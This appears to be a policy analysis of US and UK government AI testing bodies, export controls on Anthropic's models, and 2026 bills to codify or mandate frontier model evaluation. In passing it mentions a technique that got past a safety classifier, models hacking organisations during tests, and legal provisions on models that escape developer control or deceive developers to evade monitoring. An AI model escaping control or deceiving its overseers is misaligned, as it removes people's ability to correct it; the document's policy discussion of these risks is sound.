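The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly, mainly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The procedure is quick, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that this letter had not gone through interagency review.

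Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

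Both provisions existed before the dispute, but the department interpreted them very broadly. Mayer Brown notes that the department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology for the first time, where an earlier rule had covered only model weights. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

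The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested one possible defence of the letter, which is that a model's individual outputs might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. An essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that the letter named the models but did not identify any outputs or controlled items. It adds that the department may have been targeting access to outputs that did not exist yet, and that BIS has said such potential access is not a release.

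Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. The case was still pending when the department lifted the controls on 30 June, so the restriction had served its purpose before a final ruling on the theory behind it. Companies have good reason to comply with such a directive before contesting it, because breaking export-control law can bring criminal penalties.

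### CAISI's part in lifting the controls

The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that it had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter allowed access for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

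He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, in a letter described in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks offline.

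By then Anthropic had fixed the fault Amazon found by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic writes that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI published no report to check Anthropic's favourable summary against, because the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month.

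If the summary is accurate, CAISI's findings probably did not lead to the restriction, since its researchers thought well of even the old safeguards. Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and, when pressed, said that assessing such risks was CAISI's job. In S&P Global's account, he did not claim that CAISI had recommended the controls.

Transformer concludes that CAISI played only a minor part in the decision. It describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former White House adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Chris Fall, who was leading CAISI, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. But Wiles and Bessent were the ones who pressed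 the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

CAISI seems to have had a larger role in lifting the controls than in imposing them. Jacobs describes CAISI's evaluation as part of the process of restoring the model in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Officials who wanted to reopen access could use a favourable test result to justify doing so. This gave CAISI influence, but only because those officials already wanted to reopen access.

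### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. He wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

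A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. However, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the strongest version found bugs in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 participating companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Approval implies that officials could have refused a customer, not just that they knew who was taking part. Hindustan Times quoted Altman as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," which supports Axios' account.

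CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later. CAISI published no result, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests changed the model or only gave officials enough confidence to stop objecting. Transformer judged that CAISI played a peripheral part in this decision too. This is compatible with Axios' report that CAISI did the testing, because other officials had made the request and could decide when they were satisfied.

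### Whether this amounts to approval

The White House denied clearing GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This seems correct as a matter of law for GPT-5.6. No licence requirement applied to the model, so OpenAI could legally have launched it to everyone on 26 June.

Anthropic, by contrast, needed a licence from 12 June to serve foreign users, and so in practice to serve anyone. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick's own post that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

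OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government in effect took a competitor's main product off the market. Kessler explicitly linked the two in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. His answer was very close to a threat, and it weakens the claim that the route is voluntary.

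However, fear of export controls does not explain everything. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Anthropic had also cooperated by letting the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch. That did not protect Anthropic from the restriction three days after release, so developers cannot assume that voluntary testing will protect them from compulsion.

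A practice emerged that summer in which developers showed officials a new model before launch and gave CAISI and others time to test it. Senior officials outside CAISI could then ask for a limited release, and the developer waited until they raised no further concerns. CAISI regularly took part in the testing but had no decision of its own to make. Some of this practice continued where no licence was needed. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, it said it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners should receive Mythos 5.

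Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose. Tech Policy Press calls them a "blunt tool", and they cut off allied countries' cyber defenders along with potential attackers. They also worked in this case partly because the developer could not verify its customers' nationality. If it could, it could have kept serving Americans, and a licence rule for foreign nationals would have done little about misuse inside the United States.

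Members of Congress from both parties criticised the department's methods. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to governing by private letters to individual companies, and a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily improve national security. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

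### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration put more of the responsibility on the companies. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light regulatory approach, in contrast to the government reviews set up in June.

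The accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

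The board committee is a useful addition because directors have authority over their company and CAISI does not. A committee that took an auditor's warning seriously could delay a launch without any new law. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards among themselves. Auditors may use CAISI's methods or results but are not required to.

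Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports, and praised the companies for policing themselves. Five days after the signing, he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton said the force would study existing law and consider what Congress could do. He compared the task to finance, where bodies such as the Federal Reserve had developed risk models with financial firms. Those regulators already had legal powers, but the administration has announced none for the force.

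Some of its leaders do hold such powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might treat a company's broken public promise to undergo outside audits as deception, but a breach would be hard to prove without a fixed auditing standard.

### What AISI's findings changed

System cards provide the best evidence that AISI's work affects particular models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. Developers may have only partly fixed some of these vulnerabilities, so the count is a more reliable measure of what AISI found than of how much safer it made the models.

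The comparison may also be unfair to CAISI, because some of its work is classified and it may have given developers findings that they could not publish. Transformer nevertheless thinks AISI has been better at this work and credits it with routinely finding vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. AISI's larger budget and staff would help explain the difference.

AISI shares its findings within the British government through working relationships with people who have other responsibilities. Its most important partner on cyber risks is the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In September 2025, AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as its interim director. Such links make it easier for technical results to reach the people who protect government networks, though an appointment is evidence only that the channel exists.

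Narayan, the AI minister, gave the partnership a more specific task in a speech on 12 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI, the NCSC and the culture department, which now has a minister for cyber security, will develop ways to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents. The plan followed cases in which models hacked real organisations during tests. Narayan also said that ministers would lead the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems. Earlier internal exercises of this kind found more than 400 software flaws, which officials then patched.

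Ministers also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address AI-driven attacks and loss of control. Narayan said the changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. AISI tests for both kinds of risk, but he did not attribute the amendments to a particular finding. As he described them, they would help the government respond after something had gone wrong and would give AISI no say over a model's release.

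### The two institutes' influence compared

AISI appears to have had more influence on the safeguards inside new models, while CAISI has been closer to decisions about when companies may sell them. CAISI's tests came before the return of Fable 5 and the public launch of GPT-5.6. AISI's testing did not visibly delay either release. AISI had helped red-team Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic launched the model on its own schedule.

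An evaluator without powers can therefore influence a decision if people with powers listen to it, but those people do not have to prefer an official evaluator. Amazon had no public role, yet it affected the decision of 12 June more than either institute did. It could take its finding straight to senior officials, who were ready to act on it within a day. Moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House might give them similar access but make them somewhat less independent of the people making the decision.

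A testing body benefits from legal powers held elsewhere in government, most clearly when a developer declines a test. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, British ministers could only try to persuade it. They have less leverage than their American counterparts because the leading developers are based in the United States. A company that refused CAISI that autumn would have had to consider how the Commerce Department might respond.

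## Writing CAISI into statute without new powers

In 2026, lawmakers from both parties tried to establish CAISI in statute, mostly without giving it any power over developers. Codification would make the centre harder to abolish, because only Congress can repeal an act. A codifying bill usually also lists duties and a budget figure, but these guarantee less than they appear to.

The budget figure is an authorisation, which approves spending up to that sum. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriations law each year, and may provide less than the authorised sum or nothing. A duty to test models binds only the centre, so a developer can still refuse to hand over an unreleased model. The centre would then have to wait for the launch and test the version released to customers.

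### The bills and their progress

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the bill would formally establish CAISI at NIST to develop voluntary standards, performance benchmarks and evaluations with companies and federal agencies. Much of the rest is research policy, including prize competitions, public datasets and testing facilities shared with the national laboratories. The bill would also require NIST to develop red-teaming capabilities, cybersecurity toolkits and standards for watermarking synthetic content, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

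The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the same senators' bill in 2024, and supporters hoped to attach it to that year's defence bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that the attempt failed after a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected. Cruz now chairs the committee, which received the new bill the day it was introduced, according to U.S. Congress' *S. 3952* (2026). There is no sign that the committee has acted on it.

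In the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) in April. According to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026), the bill combines more than 20 earlier proposals and recommendations in six titles. One title covers standards, testing and evaluations, and the others range from government procurement to deepfakes and education. This breadth can attract many supporters but also gives members more to object to. The bill does not appear to have advanced since it was introduced.

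Obernolte had more success with a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which he introduced on 18 June with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. It then stalled. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed it as in committee in late August, and no floor vote had come to light by early December.

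All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The usual way to pass a stalled bill is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls the act one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous NDAA.

This year's defence bill is itself in difficulty. The House has passed its version, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July by 50 to 46. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the bill's future uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI measures members were trying to add in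 November mainly concerned chip exports. There is no known attempt to add any of the three CAISI bills.

Sponsors will therefore probably have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That could help the Senate bill, because Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and would be in line to replace Cruz as its chair. Obernolte will be in the minority, though the unanimous committee vote suggests his bill doesn't depend on a Republican majority.

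### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would do

The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the centre in NIST and three months to appoint a director.

The centre would have three general functions: to measure the risks of AI systems, including risks to national and economic security; to help companies and federal agencies exchange information about those risks; and to support American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. The director would also have to:

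- evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries;
- test and improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and other attacks;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them;
- compare the progress of American and adversary systems.

The director would set up a process for developers to enter voluntary agreements on access to their models. The resulting evaluations could be classified or unclassified, and would cover cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) adds AI systems that carry out AI research and development autonomously, where testing for this is practicable.

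CAISI already does most of this work. The bill gives the director 180 days to define which systems it covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. It expressly gives the director no power to make or enforce rules.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress appropriated for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Brian Babin, the committee's chair, also wanted more money but feared that a higher figure could obstruct the bill later. Transformer attributes the problem to a House procedural rule that caps such bills at an amount set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

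Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on specially paid technical experts. The bill lets the secretary hire up to 15 of them outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. This hiring power could matter more than the extra money, since CAISI competes for staff with companies that pay far more than the government. But 15 experts are few for a centre that would have to evaluate American and foreign models, develop standards and monitor progress across the field.

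The whole section of the bill would expire five years after enactment. The centre would then depend on executive decision again unless Congress passed a new act. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, the section would expire partway through fiscal 2032, the last year for which the bill authorises money.

### Political interference and the argument from durability

Supporters of codification mainly argue that it would help CAISI outlast changes of administration. At a January 2026 hearing, Obernolte said it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). He wanted a centre with a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that codifying CAISI was an important part of the administration's agenda, but he wanted the centre to concentrate on standards.

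Transformer goes further, arguing that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence. It describes three interventions in 2026. In April, Collin Burns was removed, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the publication of assessments was halted.

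The halt to publication is the best supported of the three interventions, because ABC News reported it separately. The evidence for the other two is Transformer's account. The deletion is the least serious, since the trade press had already reported the agreements. All three would still be worrying if a statute could have prevented them, so each is worth checking against the text of H.R. 9363.

The bill would not have protected Burns, because it gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The White House could still have had the Commerce secretary remove him just as quickly. The secretary appoints the director, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, and must choose someone with suitable experience. The three-month deadline applies to appointing a director after enactment, so it would not clearly prevent a long vacancy later.

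The bill also wouldn't have kept the web page online. It requires the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements but doesn't require anyone to publish them or name the companies that have signed. The secretary would have to send Congress an annual report on the centre's budget, goals, consultations and staffing gaps, but the report wouldn't have to list the agreements.

The bill addresses publication only by providing that the director "may" publish an evaluation if the director thinks it appropriate. This is slightly better than the present position, because a director who wanted to publish could argue that Congress had given the decision to the director and not to the national cyber director, who reportedly ordered the halt. But the secretary can dismiss the director at any time, so the director is unlikely to rely on that argument for long.

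The draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* prepared for introduction (U.S. Congress, 2026) required the director to publish the centre's standards, guidelines and best practices. The replacement text drops that duty, although the House Science Committee summarised the changes as "conforming and technical". Even the original wording would not have prevented the halt, because it also left publishing evaluations optional.

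Some provisions would have helped the centre in other ways. The secretary could not have abolished it by announcement, and would have needed Congress's consent to move it out of NIST. The director would also have had a right to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convened, and could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access would have addressed a weakness, since CAISI had only a marginal role when senior officials decided in June to restrict Anthropic's models.

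The right to take part might not have changed that decision, because the letter to Anthropic skipped interagency review. A right to join a formal process has little effect if officials avoid the process. The provision might help more with a standing body such as the Super Intelligence Force.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Transformer's. H.R. 9363 would protect CAISI from abolition, but the 2026 interventions changed who led the centre and what it could publish without abolishing it. Congress could address those problems without giving CAISI power over developers. It could set a fixed term for the director, require the secretary to explain a dismissal to the oversight committees, and require a public summary of each evaluation, with an exception for classified material. Such rules can be broken. Presidents must give Congress notice and reasons before removing an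 inspector general, but President Trump dismissed a group of them in January 2025 without doing so.

### Arguments against codification

One objection is that a statute can fix a body's mandate while the technology keeps changing. Officials made a similar argument in August 2026 about a proposal to formalise the federal programme that tracks software vulnerabilities. They warned against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt, even though a firmer legal basis could strengthen it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

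H.R. 9363 mostly avoids the problem of becoming outdated. The director can update the definition of the systems it covers, assess any other AI system that seems relevant and take any further action needed for the centre's general functions. The expiry date would also force Congress to review the mandate. The Senate bill has more specific instructions, including the one on watermarking, so it would probably become outdated sooner.

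Supporters of codification disagree about what the centre should focus on. Kratsios wants it to focus on standards, which he sees as NIST's strength, and the Senate bill also puts standards first. H.R. 9363 puts more weight on security and the evaluation of models. An act that listed only standards work would leave the centre's testing programme dependent, as it is now, on the wishes of the administration in office.

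Congress or an administration can also neglect a body after it is written into statute. The legal existence of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that Young and Cantwell helped to create by legislation in 2020, was never in doubt. Yet by February 2026 it had not held a public meeting since Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. An advisory panel is easier to ignore than a centre with staff and agreements with major companies, but CAISI's small budget makes it vulnerable too. Appropriators could keep it at $10 million a year under an act that authorises $20 million.

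Some people also worry that enforcement powers would harm NIST's cooperative work on standards. Companies take part by choice and share technical information with the agency, and they might share less if it could use that information to punish them. The House bill addresses this by separating the centre from regulation almost completely. Information that a company gives the centre would be exempt from public disclosure requests, the centre could publish it only with the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities.

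The bill would bar the Commerce Department from basing a restriction on information that the developer had supplied. This would do much to reassure developers, but it could reduce CAISI's influence, which depends on officials with legal powers acting on its findings. The bill does not make clear whether the rule covers CAISI's own test results. If it does, and CAISI found a serious danger in a model, the government would need separate evidence before acting on it. The rule would probably not have stopped the June restrictions, which followed a warning from Amazon, but it would have given officials another reason to look outside CAISI for their evidence.

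### Where in government the centre should sit

H.R. 9363 would put the centre in NIST by law and allow the commerce secretary to study whether to move it. The secretary "may" conduct the study if the secretary considers it appropriate, so it is optional, although Transformer writes that the bill "calls for" it. The study would compare transferring the centre to another agency of the Commerce Department with creating a new agency within the department. It could also recommend new authority and a different level of funding. The secretary would have to send a completed study to the House and Senate committees within 30 days.

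The case for keeping CAISI in NIST rests on expertise and trust. NIST's main work is measurement, and much of the difficulty in evaluating a model is measuring its abilities reliably. NIST also has no regulatory role that would make a developer hesitate to hand over a model with its safeguards removed. CAISI can already draw on other departments' experts through the TRAINS taskforce without belonging to those departments.

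The main disadvantage is the director's rank. A director in NIST reports to an under secretary, who reports to the Commerce secretary, and the June decisions involved people well above that level. Making CAISI a separate agency within Commerce would bring its director closer to the secretary and might give CAISI its own line in the budget. But CAISI would then have to build the administrative services it now shares with NIST, which would be expensive for a body authorised to receive $20 million a year.

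Moving the centre to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would put its testers next to the officials who can restrict a model, so their findings would be harder to overlook. But after the bureau's treatment of Anthropic in June, developers might become much more careful about what they showed the testers. Because access is voluntary, the centre could lose more than it gained from the move.

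Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of Commerce. Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that the candidates included the Departments of Energy, War and State. The concern was that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with an evaluator's duty to report dangers. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the War and State departments have expertise in military use and diplomacy.

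Energy is the strongest of these candidates, because its laboratories have large computers and long experience of classified science. The War Department's legal dispute with Anthropic would make it an awkward home for a centre that depends on AI developers' goodwill. The State Department is the weakest candidate, because diplomatic experience is of little use for testing models. None of the moves would remove political pressure, because the president also appoints the heads of those departments.

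While access remains voluntary, NIST seems the best of these homes. Its lack of power helps it obtain models, and the right to join interagency discussions would partly remedy its low standing without a reorganisation. The balance would change if Congress made testing compulsory, because the centre would then depend less on developers' goodwill and more on its ability to handle secrets and defend its decisions. Congress might not choose CAISI for that work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA conduct the reviews.

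## Proposals for compulsory testing and a lead role for CAISI

The codification bills would leave developers free to refuse a test. From June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and members of both parties proposed making some form of outside testing or review compulsory. The plans differ over who would test, who could stop a model and how far states could still set their own rules. Several would give the lead role to an agency other than CAISI. None had become law by early December.

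### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On 3 June OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which has three parts. One would strengthen CAISI as the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". Another would build national rules on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the third would prepare the wider government for threats to national security and public safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it could not approve or block their release.

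The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the strength of the testing requirement would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind, launches would have to wait or models would go out untested, and the companies would have strong reasons to press for release without testing. The commentary also notes that the blueprint relies on liability for severe harm to give its other duties some force, but states that liability as a single principle, which would still have to be turned into a rule that courts could apply.

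OpenAI repeated its call in September. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) for mandatory national rules for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. One of the bills would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, though OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for such assessments.

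OpenAI would gain predictability from such a system. By September it had held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, with no written rule on when the wait would end. A fixed procedure, run by an agency it knows and that has no veto, would suit it better. Large companies can also afford compulsory reviews more easily than small ones. The narrow scope Lehane proposes partly addresses that concern by exempting small developers, but a company growing towards the frontier would still bear the full cost once it got there.

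Anthropic also published a framework in June, and later turned it into a draft bill that it circulated among lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy of the bill on 16 October. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies only to developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the draft bill, these developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

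The draft gives the government only a narrow power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it because of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. The power could still be used, since the test concerns future harm, but officials would have to persuade a judge that their forecast was sound, possibly within days.

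These terms would have helped Anthropic in June, when a private letter from the Commerce Department led it to switch off two models. The draft would have required the department to convince a judge first. Amazon's finding would have been weak evidence of a risk to 50 lives, at least if Anthropic was right that less capable models could do the same things.

Transformer's editor, Hashim (2026), wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the main House bill and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. He is right about speed, because in June the department acted without going to court, but it relied on a contested reading of export-control law that a court might have rejected. Anthropic's draft would replace this broad but legally doubtful power with a narrow but secure one. Whether that is an improvement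 depends on how often a model would worry officials but fall short of the danger a judge would require.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

The main House bill began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have given CAISI a much larger role than would the narrow codification bill that Obernolte introduced two weeks later. The draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) authorises $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, ten times what it receives in appropriations, and allows CAISI to charge fees to large developers and auditors. It lists 27 duties for the director, including curating a list of occupations that need more training.

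The most important of these duties is to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check a developer's compliance and judge whether its safety practices are adequate. CAISI would set their qualifications, review their reports and discipline those that fell short. The listed duties would not give CAISI power to approve or halt a model. If an audit revealed a violation, CAISI would refer the case to the attorney general. Its own research would rely on IVO reports and public or "voluntarily provided" information, so a developer could still decline to give CAISI a model.

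The draft also includes the codification bill's bar on regulating a company with information that the company gave CAISI. This conflicts with another clause, which directs CAISI to refer matters arising from the audits for enforcement. Read literally, the bar would stop the government from acting on much of what the audits found.

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. They introduced its frontier provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four co-sponsors from both parties. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says the seven weeks between the discussion draft and the introduced bill were fast for Congress, and credits the sponsors with closing gaps and tightening deadlines.

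The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also takes the lead role away from CAISI. It gives the work of licensing IVOs and writing the rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint. The bill's defined terms include the under secretary but not CAISI. If Congress also passed Obernolte's codification bill, the Commerce Department would have a regulator and a separate testing centre without regulatory power. Developers might then find it easier to be open with the centre, but the regulator would still need a source of good technical advice.

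The July text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over that period need an IVO. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if better training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models with less computing.

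An IVO's assessment would go beyond the yearly audit, which checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. The developer hires the IVO and must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether the plan is good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the IVO wide discretion.

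The bill defines catastrophic risk in almost the same terms as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The July version requires the harm to come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft lacked this limit, which the state laws contain. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

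If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. The secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The order could target particular users, purposes or channels of access, which would make it more precise than the June export controls. It must also state the conditions for lifting it.

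By November, Trahan was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), still considered the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three serious frontier bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

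### SAFE AI and MONITOR

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest in assigning testing to the government. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In their joint statement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy emphasized clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

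Under the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

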